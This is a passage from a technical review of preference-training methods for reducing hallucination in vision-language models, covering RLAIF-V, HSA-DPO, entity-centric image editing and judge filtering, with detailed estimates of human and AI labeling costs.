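Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, replaced GPT-4V with open models and gave the models a much simpler task. Several of these researchers had also worked on RLHF-V, the set of human corrections, and they were again concerned with irrelevant differences between the two responses in a pair. Responses from different models differ in tone, vocabulary and layout as well as in accuracy. Responses from the same model are mostly alike in style, so more of the difference between them is factual.

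The labels come about in five steps:

1. The target model writes several responses to the same image and prompt, with the same settings but different random seeds.
2. A small language model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, splits each response into single factual claims and leaves out opinions.
3. The language model turns every claim into a yes-or-no question.
4. The labeler model receives the image and one question at a time, and the pipeline records the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no".
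5. A claim counts as rejected if "no" is more likely than "yes", and the response with fewer rejected claims becomes the preferred one.

In symbols, the score of a response $y$ is

$$S(y) = -\,n_{\text{rej}}(y), \qquad n_{\text{rej}}(y) = \text{the number of claims } c \text{ in } y \text{ with } p_{\text{no}}(c) > p_{\text{yes}}(c)$$

where $p_{\text{yes}}(c)$ and $p_{\text{no}}(c)$ are the labeler's probabilities for the two answers to the question about claim $c$.

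Take again the photograph of a dog to the left of a couch, with two books on the couch and a bare wall behind it. One sampled response is "A dog lies to the right of a couch. Three books are on the couch, and a clock hangs above it." With invented probabilities, the labeler's answers might look like this:

| Question | Yes | No | Result | Actual claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a dog lying down? | 0.97 | 0.02 | accepted | true |
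| Is the dog to the right of the couch? | 0.55 | 0.43 | accepted | false |
| Are there three books on the couch? | 0.31 | 0.67 | rejected | false |
| Does a clock hang above the couch? | 0.06 | 0.93 | rejected | false |

The response scores −2, although it has three errors. Suppose a second sample reads "A dog rests beside a couch with two books on it. The room feels peaceful." The splitting step drops the remark about the room, the labeler accepts the remaining claims, and the response scores 0. A third sample, "A dog lies to the left of a couch. Three books are on the couch," scores −1. The three responses form three pairs, in which the second is preferred to both others and the third is preferred to the first.

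These pairs are still ranking labels, so pairing the third response with the first can't teach the model the right number of books, because neither response gives it. Counting can also reward vagueness, as in the second response, which gets a perfect score partly because it says "beside" without specifying left or right.

Yu and colleagues keep at most two random pairs per instruction. They also drop pairs in which the preferred response is too short, until preferred and rejected responses differ in length by less than one word on average. They then train the target model with DPO and repeat the process with new responses from the updated model. Each round corrects some of the model's mistakes, and the new responses show which ones remain for the next round to address. The four rounds use 4,000 instructions each, or 16,000 in total.

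They ran this process on two models. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 had a much larger labeler, LLaVA-NeXT with 34 billion parameters. OmniLMM, a stronger open model with 12 billion parameters, labeled its own responses. Yu and colleagues also tested Silkie, which makes it possible to compare the reductions on the same benchmarks:

| Target model | Labeler | Object HalBench | MHumanEval | MMHal-Bench |
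|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat (becomes Silkie) | GPT-4V, whole responses | 40.4% → 27.1% | 61.0% → 54.1% | 38.5% → 32.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-NeXT 34B, single claims | 54.5% → 10.5% | 67.1% → 44.5% | 63.5% → 32.3% |
| OmniLMM 12B | itself, single claims | 19.4% → 4.5% | 52.7% → 35.6% | 36.5% → 32.3% |

These are all response-level hallucination rates. The MHumanEval results are the most convincing, because people judged the answers and counted every type of error. For LLaVA-1.5, the number of hallucinated responses fell from 98 to 65 out of 146, too large a drop to be due to chance. For Silkie, it fell from 89 to 79. The starting models differ, so the table doesn't show exactly how much better claim checking is, but the gap is large.

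The trained LLaVA-1.5 also hallucinated less than its labeler, which had hallucination rates of 12.6% on Object HalBench and 53.4% on MHumanEval. LLaVA-1.5 could hardly have achieved this by copying the labeler's own descriptions, so the result is good evidence that a model can check claims more reliably than it writes them. OmniLMM's results support the same conclusion, since no stronger model judged its responses.

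The trained OmniLMM had lower hallucination rates than GPT-4V on Object HalBench and MHumanEval, but not on MMHal-Bench. GPT-4V's rates on the three benchmarks were 13.6%, 45.9% and 28.1%. Yu and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare the two models' answers, based on a description of each image of about 700 words. OmniLMM's win rate was 58.1% on accuracy but only 28.3% when helpfulness also counted, so its lower hallucination rates on two benchmarks do not make it the better model overall.

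### Why smaller judgments work better

Yu and colleagues tested the claim-checking step by removing it. In one version, the labeler gave each whole response a single score based on a long list of criteria. People then judged whether the preferred response in each resulting pair was at least as good as the other.

| Source of the labels | Agreement with people | Object HalBench after training |
|---|---|---|
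| Claim checking | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| Claim checking with a smaller labeler (OmniLMM 12B) | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| VLFeedback, rated by GPT-4V | 92.3% | 37.9% |
| Whole-response scores from the open labeler | 66.7% | 53.1% |

LLaVA-1.5 started at 54.5%, so training on the whole-response scores had almost no effect. An open model of that period was not good enough to grade a full paragraph about an image, but splitting the paragraph made the same kind of model useful. The whole-response prompt also covered helpfulness, so some of the difference may come from asking about accuracy alone. The percentages in the three rows without GPT-4V are consistent with a sample of only 30 pairs, or a multiple of 30, so differences of a few points between them may mean little.

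The 92.3% for VLFeedback is compatible with the 76% that Li and colleagues found. Their test required a rater to pick the same winner, while the VLFeedback figure also counts a pair as correct if people find the two responses equally good.

More surprisingly, training on VLFeedback gave worse results than training on the smaller labeler's preferences, although people agreed with VLFeedback's labels at least as often and both sets had the same number of examples. The likely reason is where the responses came from. VLFeedback compares text from a dozen models, most of which behave differently from LLaVA-1.5, while claim checking compares LLaVA-1.5's own samples. Correct labels on other models' mistakes may be less useful for training LLaVA-1.5 than slightly less reliable labels on its own.

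This rule has exceptions. Yu and colleagues trained four other models, including both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, on the pairs from OmniLMM's first round. Hallucination fell in all four, and in some it fell by more than in OmniLMM.

How the claims are combined also matters. When Yu and colleagues ranked responses by the share of rejected claims instead of their number, agreement with people fell from 96.7% to 83.3%, and the MHumanEval rate after training was 53.4% instead of 41.8%. Under this ranking, a response with two false claims out of 20 ranks above one with a single false claim out of five, so a model can improve its score by adding safe statements while keeping its errors.

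Counting errors has the opposite weakness, since a response can score well by claiming less. RLAIF-V training doesn't seem to have reduced coverage in practice. Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, report that LLaVA-1.5 mentioned 51.4% of the annotated objects in AMBER's images both before and after the training, while the share of responses with an invented object fell from 36.4% to 16.4%. Balancing the length of the two responses may have helped. But coverage counts only objects, so it would not detect a shift from "to the left of" to "beside".

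### Where the labeler goes wrong

Han and colleagues built a similar pipeline in which the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 checks its own responses. They had noticed that the model would mention a potted plant in a description and then correctly answer "no" when asked whether the image contained one. They checked 100 of its yes-or-no answers by hand. Its "no" answers were right 94% of the time for the existence of objects, 80% for attributes and 77% for relations such as position. For "yes" answers, the figures were 97%, 82% and 74%.

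So roughly one in four of its judgments about relations is wrong. Random mistakes would only weaken the training signal, but a model that checks itself may repeat the mistake it made in the description. If it wrote "right of the couch" because it can't tell left from right in that image, it will probably answer the question wrongly too. For descriptions, Han and colleagues found that claims about the existence of objects gave the most useful signal, and they used only those. They used claims about attributes and relations only in a second set of examples, which was based on questions about images.

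Their results on AMBER's yes-or-no questions show where such training helps. They tested LLaVA-1.5 in its original form, after RLAIF-V training, and after training on its own checks:

| Accuracy on AMBER questions | Original model | RLAIF-V | Self-checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of objects | 71.5% | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Attributes | 72.0% | 68.4% | 76.5% |
| Relations | 73.9% | 51.4% | 64.5% |

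Both methods made the model much better at recognizing that an object is absent. But all of AMBER's existence questions ask about absent objects, so a model that simply answered "no" more often would also improve. Accuracy on relations fell under both methods, and by more than 20 points under RLAIF-V. The labels may not be the only cause, since both methods train mainly on long answers and AMBER's questions need a single word. But the pattern is consistent with the labeler's error rates, and it suggests that the large reductions on Object HalBench overstate how much hallucination fell overall.

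The open-ended benchmarks show the same pattern. Self-checking reduced LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 53.6% to 4.7%, the lowest in Han and colleagues' comparison. On MMHal-Bench, which includes counting and spatial questions, the rate fell only from 51.0% to 44.8%, or six answers out of 96. The newer Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion parameters, started with a lower rate on Object HalBench and improved less, from 15.1% to 11.5%. The share of its AMBER descriptions with an invented object fell from 26.6% to 25.2%.

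Han and colleagues describe the method as free of outside supervision. The judgments are, but the pipeline relies on GPT-4 to extract the claims about attributes and relations and turn them into questions. This task is much easier than judging an image, and RLAIF-V shows that a small open model can be trained to do it.

### Sentences rewritten by a model

Claim checking finds errors but doesn't correct them. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) also tried to automate the human correction format. Their method, HSA-DPO, uses a strong labeler to train a detector. The detector marks errors in new responses, and another model rewrites those responses to fix them.

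GPT-4 and GPT-4V first label a limited number of responses sentence by sentence. For each hallucinated sentence, they name the type of error (object, attribute or relationship), explain it, and rate its severity from 1 for a minor detail to 3 for an error that changes the whole scene. GPT-4V is given the image when it labels answers to reasoning questions. GPT-4 labels image descriptions without the image, by comparing them with annotations from Visual Genome, a large collection of photographs in which people have marked objects, attributes and relations.

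Xiao and colleagues then train an open model, InternVL-Chat-Plus, to produce the same kind of labels from the image alone. This detector lists the errors in new responses from the target model, and the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 uses the list to rewrite each response. As with a human correction, the original becomes the rejected response and the rewrite becomes the preferred one.

The loss also takes severity into account. With $h$ as the log-ratio from ordinary DPO, it is

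$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - \bar{s}\,h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad \bar{s} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} s_j$$

- $y_w$ is the rewritten response and $y_l$ the original one.
- $T$ is the number of sentences in the original response.
- $s_j$ is the severity score of sentence $j$, which is 0 if the sentence has no error.
- $\bar{s}$ is the average severity, which sets how much the rejected response counts.

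A rejected response of five sentences has an average severity of 0.6 (3/5) if it contains one major error and 1.2 (6/5) if it contains two. Plain DPO always uses a weight of 1, so under this formula the response with one major error counts for less than it would in plain DPO, and the response with two counts for more. The severity weights had a small effect on the results. The Object HalBench rate was 5.3% with them and 6.7% without them, a difference of about four responses if each of the 300 images counts once.

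Both results are far below LLaVA-1.5's initial 46.3%. On AMBER, the share of responses with an invented object fell from 36.4% to 13.4%, while coverage fell from 51.0% to 47.3%. (The abstract gives relative reductions of 76.3% and 36.1% for the two benchmarks, but the results in the paper come to 89% and 63%.) The average grade on MMHal-Bench changed much less, rising from 2.42 to 2.61.

Nearly all of the improvement depends on the detector. When LLaVA-1.5 rewrote responses without a list of errors, training on the rewritten versions reduced the Object HalBench rate only to 42.1%. The model could apparently correct errors it was given but couldn't find them itself, at least while rewriting a whole response. Han and colleagues later got good results from the same family of models by asking about one object at a time, so the problem seems to lie as much in the size of the task as in the model's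 visual ability.

On a test set that Xiao and colleagues labeled by hand, the detector found 88.8% of all hallucinations, and 87.8% of the segments it flagged were real hallucinations. About one flag in eight is therefore false and may lead the rewriting model to remove something true, which could explain part of the loss of coverage. On the same test, GPT-4V found 98.7% of the hallucinations, but only 59.7% of the segments it flagged were real hallucinations, so a pipeline that let it flag errors directly would delete a lot of correct text.

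Xiao and colleagues point out that their pipeline needs no ground-truth data, but this is true only once the detector has been trained. The detector's training data draw on GPT-4, GPT-4V and the human annotations in Visual Genome, so the method still relies heavily on human work done for another purpose. Yu and colleagues add that the detector has 40 billion parameters, about three times as many as the LLaVA-1.5 model that does the rewriting. They also object that the method addresses only errors about objects and their properties in image descriptions. Xiao and colleagues saw little improvement on relations and actions, which they suspect is because their training data contain too few such errors.

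Ranking a model's own responses keeps both sides of the pair on-policy, but Yang and colleagues point out that the preferred response is then less reliable than an expert's revision. HSA-DPO falls between these two approaches, because LLaVA-1.5 rewrites the responses and the new text probably stays close to its usual style. This may be one reason for HSA-DPO's good results, although Xiao and colleagues didn't test it.

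### Edited images and second opinions

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, create errors deliberately, which avoids much of the need to find them. They start from an image, an instruction and a response that they assume to be correct, and change the entities mentioned in them. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, lists these entities, an object detector locates them in the image, and the image generator Stable Diffusion removes or replaces 30% of them. CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, checks that the edit worked.

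If Stable Diffusion removes the books from the dog photograph, for example, the sentence "Two books are on the couch" becomes false without any change to its wording. Training then compares the same response under the two images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y, v_w) - h(y, v_l)\,]\big)$$

Here $h(y, v)$ is the usual log-ratio of the response $y$ when the input contains image $v$, with $v_w$ as the original image and $v_l$ as the edited one. Because the text is the same on both sides, a preference for longer answers or certain phrases cannot lower this loss. The model has to make the sentence about the books more likely when the image shows books than when it doesn't. Wu and colleagues add a second loss of the same kind for altered instructions and a third, ordinary one for pairs of responses. All three losses give extra weight to the words for the chosen entities,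 much as dense DPO does to corrected words.

The response pairs came from either RLAIF-V's data or POVID, an older dataset of about 17,000 examples in which GPT-4V had inserted plausible errors into existing answers. With RLAIF-V's data, the hallucination rate of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on Object HalBench fell from 52.3% to 7.2%, compared with 19.1% for ordinary DPO on the same data. With POVID, it fell only to 38.1%, so good response pairs still matter a great deal. However, the method reached 11.2% with RLAIF-V's data even without the loss for response pairs. That version still depended partly on the labeler's judgment, because it paired both images with the response the labeler had preferred.

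The method has weaknesses. An error that Stable Diffusion can depict isn't necessarily one that the target model tends to make, and any false statement in the original response becomes part of the preferred response. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they address only errors about entities, and they don't report coverage. The trained model's score on MME's perception tasks fell from 1,497 to 1,390, so it lost some general visual skill, though ordinary DPO lowered the score slightly more.

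In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) addressed a different problem. A rewritten response can keep the old error or introduce a new one. They had two small commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini, check each of the 8,386 pairs released by Xiao and colleagues against its image. Each judge was to approve a pair if the rewritten response fit the image clearly better, kept the essential correct content and added no important error. A pair needed approval from only one judge. If both rejected it, LLaVA-1.5 tried to repair the preferred response, and a third model, GPT-4.1-mini, decided whether the repair was good enough.

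The judges approved 7,818 pairs, or 93%, and another 244 passed after repair. Alqahtani and colleagues then added short text examples of a good pair and a bad pair to the prompt and repeated the process. The number of rejected pairs more than doubled, from 568 to 1,254. The images and responses were the same, so the judges' standard depends heavily on the prompt. The filter is also lenient because one approval is enough to keep a pair, even when the judges disagree.

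The filtering made little difference to the trained models. Without it, ordinary DPO reduced the Object HalBench rate of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 from 53.0% to 37.7%. The rate was 36.0% with the first filter and 40.3% with the second, stricter one. If these rates come from 300 responses, they correspond to 113, 108 and 121 hallucinated responses, and chance could easily explain differences that small. The filtered versions also used a different loss, and Alqahtani and colleagues ran each version only once. On AMBER, all versions reduced the share of responses with an invented object from 35.9% to between 25% and 27%, and coverage fell by one to two points.

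These reductions are much smaller than those Xiao and colleagues reported for their method. Alqahtani and colleagues used a smaller model and trained it for a single pass through the data, which may account for much of the difference, but the results show that the released pairs don't guarantee a rate near 5%. No human annotators checked the judges' decisions, so nobody knows how many of the 568 rejected pairs were bad, or how many bad pairs remain among the 7,818.

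## What a label costs in money, time and computing

A person's judgment of a response about an image costs from about one cent for a yes-or-no check to about two dollars for a full correction of a long description. A labeler model's judgment costs roughly half a cent to five cents. Two of the papers on AI feedback report that human labels cost more than 40 times as much as AI labels, but both leave out computing costs, and neither makes a like-for-like comparison.

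### Published prices

Sun and colleagues spent $3,000 on their 10,000 human rankings, or 30 cents each. For AI feedback, Li and colleagues report an average cost of 0.4 cents for each instruction that GPT-4V labeled in VLFeedback. Wu and colleagues paid 0.7 cents in fees for each entry in their dataset of edited images. In *RE-ALIGN*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025) spent about $90 on GPT-4o-mini for a dataset based on 11,000 images, or about 0.8 cents per image.

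| Dataset | Price per item | What the price buys | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | $0.30 | a person's choice between two responses | generating the responses |
| Li and colleagues | $0.004 | GPT-4V's ratings of four responses on three criteria | generating the responses |
| Wu and colleagues | $0.007 | GPT-4o-mini's text work for one edited image and one edited instruction | 8.3 seconds of GPU time and the original dataset |
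| Xing and colleagues | about $0.008 | GPT-4o-mini's text work for one image | the model that writes the rejected response |

The items being priced differ a lot. Each of Sun and colleagues' rankings gives one preference pair, while each of Li and colleagues' GPT-4V queries gives almost five on average, so a pair from GPT-4V costs less than a tenth of a cent. In the two methods that use GPT-4o-mini, the money pays for creating errors rather than judging the target model's answers. In Xing and colleagues' pipeline, GPT-4o-mini blanks out the words for objects, attributes and relations in a good response. A vision-language model then fills in the blanks based on a different but similar photograph, and its version becomes the rejected response.

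Li and colleagues give two inconsistent comparisons of the price of a GPT-4V label with that of a human ranking from Sun and colleagues. Their table lists the human ranking at $0.50, 125 times the $0.004 price of a GPT-4V label. Their text puts the GPT-4V label at about 1/45 of the human price, which implies about $0.18 per ranking. Sun and colleagues report $0.30 per ranking, which is 75 times the GPT-4V price.

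The $0.004 itself also looks too low. The price of a query to a commercial model is

$$c = p_{\text{in}}\,T_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{out}}\,T_{\text{out}}$$

- $c$ is the cost of one query.
- $T_{\text{in}}$ is the number of input tokens, including those that represent the image.
- $T_{\text{out}}$ is the number of tokens the model writes.
- $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token.

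When OpenAI opened GPT-4V to developers in November 2023, it charged $0.01 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.03 per 1,000 output tokens. At those prices, $0.004 would pay for 133 output tokens, or about 100 words, and none of the input, which included the image and four responses. GPT-4V had to write twelve ratings with a reason for each. As a rough guess, a query might use 1,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens. It would then cost 2.2 cents, and all 82,400 queries would cost about $1,800 instead of $330. A human ranking would cost 14 times as much as a GPT-4V query, which is still a large gap but much smaller than any of the three published ratios.

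Wu and colleagues estimate that manual annotation would cost $0.30 per entry, about 43 times the $0.007 they report for their own method. They don't explain the estimate. It happens to equal Sun and colleagues' price for a ranking, which is an easier job than editing an image and an instruction by hand. Wu and colleagues' $0.007 leaves out the image editing, which takes 8.3 seconds per entry on an A100, an Nvidia data-center GPU. If the GPU rents for $2 an hour, the editing adds about half a cent per entry and the ratio falls to about 26.

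The computing costs below are calculated at $2 per GPU-hour. Rental prices vary by provider and year, so the GPU-hours are more reliable than the dollar figures.

### How long people take

The price of a human label depends mainly on how long it takes. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *onPanda*, timed three annotators on 21 requests for image descriptions. Most of the team works at the AI company StepFun, which developed the annotation tool that gives the paper its name. An open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, wrote the descriptions, and the annotators worked in three ways:

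- In post-editing, they rewrote a description until it was good enough to use as training data. This is the closest of the three to the segment corrections in RLHF-V.
- In ranking, they put four descriptions in order and noted whether the best one was good enough.
- In token-level correction, they found the first wrong token and chose or typed a replacement. The model then rewrote everything after it, and they repeated this until the description was good enough.

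Each annotator used all three methods, but never on the same request twice. The last column below shows the cost of the mean times at a wage of $10 per hour.

| Method | Median time | Mean time | Preference pairs per request | Pay per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-editing | 681 s | 711 s | 0.95 | $1.98 |
| Ranking four descriptions | 336 s | 684 s | 6 | $1.90 |
| Token-level correction | 330 s | 516 s | 7.43 | $1.43 |

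The abstract emphasizes median times, and by the median, token-level correction takes 52% less time than post-editing. But total wages depend on the mean, which is 27.5% lower. Ranking is twice as fast as post-editing by the median but only 4% faster by the mean, because reading four long descriptions takes a very long time on the hard requests. Choosing between two responses, as Sun and colleagues' crowdworkers did, should be quicker.

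So correcting one response may cost little more than ranking four. Ranking yields six pairs and correcting yields only one, but for 10 of the 21 requests, none of the four responses was good enough to train on, so the preferred response in every pair from those requests is flawed.

Token-level correction is faster than post-editing partly because the same mistake often recurs within a description. Someone post-editing has to fix every occurrence, but in token-level correction the model rewrites the text after the first fix and usually stays consistent with it. Token-level correction also takes little typing. In the responses StepFun's annotators have approved in regular production, the model generated 97.0% of the tokens, annotators picked 2.1% from the model's suggestions, and they typed only 0.9%.

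The method also yields the most pairs and takes a mean of 69 seconds per pair, compared with about 750 seconds for post-editing. However, the pairs from one request are all versions of the same description, so a model probably learns less from seven of them than from seven pairs about different images.

The study is too small to settle which method is fastest. Each annotator handled only seven requests per method, and each method used different software, which may explain some of the difference in speed. The annotators also had to fix any problem with a description, including those unrelated to hallucination. Still, as a rough guide, correcting a long description by hand takes about 12 minutes.

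### What 1,400 corrections probably cost

Li and colleagues' table of annotation costs has no figure for RLHF-V, so its cost has to be estimated, mainly from a wage and the time each correction takes.

An hourly wage of $10 is a reasonable choice. Yu and colleagues paid this on average for a similar task in RLAIF-V, where annotators corrected and extended image descriptions of about 700 words for a new benchmark. They hired only people whose English was at the level of a TOEFL score of 110 out of 120.

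The annotation time is less certain. For an average RLHF-V response of 64 words, the annotator has to study the image, check every statement, and rewrite two or three segments. Two minutes would be fast, and five seems realistic. The mean post-editing time in the onPanda study, twelve minutes, is probably too long for such short responses, but it can serve as an upper limit.

Annotators' pay is only part of the cost. Someone has to write the guidelines, train the annotators and review their work, and some labels turn out to be unusable. The total cost per usable label is

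$$c = \frac{w\,(t + r)}{a} + \frac{F}{n}$$

- $w$ is the hourly wage.
- $t$ is the time an annotator spends on one label, in hours.
- $r$ is the time a reviewer spends on it, in hours.
- $a$ is the share of labels that pass review.
- $F$ is the fixed cost of guidelines and training.
- $n$ is the number of usable labels.

The table assumes that 90% of the corrections pass and that guidelines and training take 40 paid hours, which cost $400 at $10 an hour. All of these inputs except the wage are guesses.

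| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to correct a response | 2 min | 5 min | 12 min |
| Time to review it | 1 min | 2 min | 4 min |
| Annotators' pay per correction | $0.33 | $0.83 | $2.00 |
| Annotators' pay for 1,400 corrections | $470 | $1,170 | $2,800 |
| Full cost per usable correction | $0.84 | $1.58 | $3.25 |
| Full cost of 1,400 usable corrections | $1,180 | $2,210 | $4,550 |

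In the middle case, a correction costs 83 cents in pay, nearly three times as much as one of Sun and colleagues' rankings. The full set of corrections still costs less than half of their $3,000 because it has only a seventh as many labels. Annotating it takes 117 hours, or about a week for three people.

The extra costs nearly double the price per correction. The fixed $400 matters most for small datasets, since it adds 29 cents to each of 1,400 corrections but only 7 cents to each of the 5,700 in the later public version of RLHF-V.

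Published descriptions of annotation work suggest these allowances are modest. For the benchmark in RLAIF-V, at least two graduate students verified each description, which also went through at least three rounds of changes. For *HalDec-Bench* (2025), which tests systems that detect hallucinations in captions, the crowdworkers' labels went through a separate review, and the organizers replaced annotators who did not meet their criteria.

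*HalDec-Bench* also gives a reason to expect the price per corrected error to rise, even if the time per response stays about the same. Its captions come from state-of-the-art models, whose hallucinations are often too subtle to notice at first glance. Muffin made so many mistakes that an annotator could always find one quickly. A better model makes fewer and less obvious mistakes, so an annotator may spend several minutes on a response and find nothing wrong.

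### Checking is cheaper than correcting

Annotators work much faster when they only have to judge whether a statement is true. *DreamRealm* (Cui, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports 500 reviews per annotator-hour, or one every 7.2 seconds. The method takes a wrong answer that the target model tends to give and edits the image until the answer becomes true. For example, if the model says "large" when asked the size of a small red block, an image generator enlarges the block. An annotator then judges whether the edited image supports the answer.

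The annotation company charges 0.0568 yuan per review, or about 0.8 cents at seven yuan to the dollar. That works out to about $4 per hour, so the price is low partly because the pay is low. At $10 per hour, a review would cost 2 cents, and a five-minute correction would cost about 40 times as much.

The comparison makes checking look cheaper than it is, though, because a correction covers a whole response, while many of the answers checked in DreamRealm are just a number, a color or a time. Three in ten of the approved pairs are general counting questions. If a 64-word description contains ten claims, checking them all at the same speed takes 72 seconds and costs 20 cents, about a quarter of the price of a correction. The real cost may be higher, because reviewers in DreamRealm could discard any case they were unsure about, and Cui and colleagues don't report how often the reviewers' judgments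 were right.

Checking also doesn't supply the right answer. Getting corrected text for the price of a check requires a model to write the correction and a person to approve it, so the cost depends on how many of the model's attempts are good.

In DreamRealm, 137,097 of the 142,647 candidates that reached the editing stage led to a successful edit, but only 43,483 (30.5% of the candidates) ended up in the dataset with human approval. Each approved pair therefore required about 3.2 edited images, at 0.35 yuan each, and as many reviews, assuming that people reviewed every successful edit. Together these cost 1.28 yuan (18 cents), more than 20 times the price of a single review. The total excludes failed attempts at image generation and the fees for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Google model that screened the edits before people saw them.

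Most of the 18 cents pays for images. A pipeline that only rewrites text would avoid that expense, and if most of its rewrites were good, human approval might add only a few cents to each pair.

### Computing for labels from open models

Labels from open models have no price per query, but they take a lot of GPU time. Yu and colleagues report that collecting the data for the 7-billion-parameter RLAIF-V model took 48 hours on eight A100s, or 384 GPU-hours for 16,000 instructions. They also needed about 14 GPU-hours to prepare the small language model that splits responses into claims. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total is about $795, or 5 cents per instruction. The cost per instruction would range from 2.5 cents at $1 per GPU-hour to 10 cents at $4.

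By this estimate, an RLAIF-V label costs 12 times Li and colleagues' published price for GPT-4V, and more than twice the 2.2 cents that seems a more likely price. One reason is that the 34-billion-parameter labeler answers a separate question about every claim. Another is that the 384 GPU-hours include generating the responses, while Li and colleagues' price excludes generating the 330,000 or more responses from their 12 models.

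Data collection for RLAIF-V was no faster when OmniLMM judged its own responses, and still took 50 hours on the same hardware. OmniLMM probably took longer to generate responses than the 7-billion-parameter model did, which would offset any time saved by using a smaller labeler.

A human ranking at 30 cents costs about six times as much as an RLAIF-V label. The gap is wider for a university group that already owns the GPUs, because the extra cost of running them for two days is mostly electricity. For a group that rents them, AI feedback from open models costs $795, about two-thirds of the $1,180 that 1,400 human corrections would cost in the fast case.

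### Training, testing and relabeling

The number of labels also affects the cost of training. The table gives the amount of data in each paper's own units.

| Model | Training data | Training time | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V, 13B | 1,400 corrections | under 1 hour on 8 A100s | under 8 | under $16 |
| Wu and colleagues, 7B, with POVID | 17,332 entries | 4 hours on 8 A100s | 32 | $64 |
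| RLAIF-V, 7B | 16,000 instructions | 6 hours on 8 A100s | 48 | $96 |
| RLAIF-V, 12B | 16,000 instructions | 8 hours on 8 A100s | 64 | $128 |
| Wu and colleagues, 7B, with RLAIF-V's data | 81,342 entries | about 12 hours on 8 A100s | about 96 | $192 |
| Silkie, 7B | 399,400 pairs | up to 20 hours on 16 A100s | up to 320 | up to $640 |

Training RLHF-V adds almost nothing to the cost of its corrections, even though Yu and colleagues went through the data seven times. One training run for Silkie can cost almost twice as much as its GPT-4V labels, which cost $330 at the published price. Developers rarely train only once, because every change of settings requires another run. A large set of cheap labels therefore costs more to use than its price per label suggests, unless the developer trains on only part of it. In RLAIF-V, limiting the data to two pairs per instruction reduced the training cost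 and made results only slightly worse.

Training time depends on more than the amount of data. Xing and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on their data in 35 minutes on four A6000 Ada GPUs, or 2.3 GPU-hours. They went through the data once and updated only a small set of added weights, a common way to save memory and time.

Evaluation also costs money. Xing and colleagues spent about $30 on GPT-4 to grade answers on two benchmarks, a third of what they had spent on the dataset. Human evaluation is more expensive, so researchers cut it back. In RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues had people judge only whether each MHumanEval response contained a hallucination, without marking the wrong segments or the types of error. The human judgments therefore can't show which kinds of errors RLAIF-V removed.

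Both kinds of labels also become somewhat less useful when the target model changes, because they describe the mistakes of the model that wrote the responses. Yu and colleagues say that human corrections are hard to collect for every model because they are expensive. In the public RLHF-V dataset, Muffin wrote 38.7% of the responses and the original LLaVA wrote 28.8%. None came from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which many later studies train on this data.

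Collecting 1,400 new corrections for a new model would cost about $1,800 in the middle case if the old guidelines still worked, and would take annotators a week or more. Repeating RLAIF-V's data collection would cost about $770 and take two days. The difference in time matters more for methods that need new labels during training, such as RLAIF-V, where each round takes about 12 hours of computing. If people did the labeling, training would have to pause after every round until they finished.

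## How far hallucination falls as examples are added

Most of the fall in hallucination seems to come from the first few thousand examples. In one 2026 experiment, training on 5,200 preference pairs cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's image descriptions with an invented object from 51.4% to 12.2%, and adding another 5,700 pairs cut it by less than two more percentage points. But the trained model's descriptions also included fewer of the objects that were in the images, so part of the improvement came from less complete descriptions.

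### 200 corrections against 2,200 rankings

In RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues trained their model on growing portions of the 1,400 human corrections and tested each version on MHumanEval. The share of responses with a hallucination and the number of hallucinated segments both fell quickly, and Yu and colleagues expected more corrections to bring further gains. Hallucination fell more slowly when they used 2,200 of Sun and colleagues' rankings, and 200 corrections reduced it about as much as all 2,200 rankings.

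The corrections and rankings were tested on the same target model with the same test, but the rankings were of another model's responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label's form. The loss probably differed too, since dense DPO requires a record of which words an annotator corrected. Too little training is unlikely to explain the rankings' weak result. If both sets went through the usual seven passes in batches of 32, the model received about 44 updates from the 200 corrections and about 480 from the rankings.

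The test is too small to support a figure as exact as 200 corrections. If the curve starts from the model fine-tuned on VQAv2, it spans only 14 of the 146 responses, so the number of corrections equivalent to 2,200 rankings could be much lower or several times higher.

The elevenfold ratio also depends on how little the rankings reduced hallucination. If adding rankings barely helps, a few corrections will match any number of them. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) used ordinary DPO to train the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on 10,000 human rankings from Sun and colleagues' dataset. The model's hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose from 54.7% to 58.3%, while the share of its AMBER responses with an invented object fell from 36.4% to 33.7%. So Yu and colleagues' result is better evidence that these rankings were poor training data than that a correction is generally worth eleven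 rankings.

### VLFeedback's slow start

Li and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern when they trained Qwen-VL-Chat on different fractions of VLFeedback. Scores barely moved with less than a fifth of the data. On MM-Vet, a test that combines several visual skills, the untrained model scored 45.7, and the model trained on a fifth of the data (about 16,500 instructions, or 80,000 pairs) scored 45.1. From there the score rose to 49.9 with the full set and showed no sign of leveling off.

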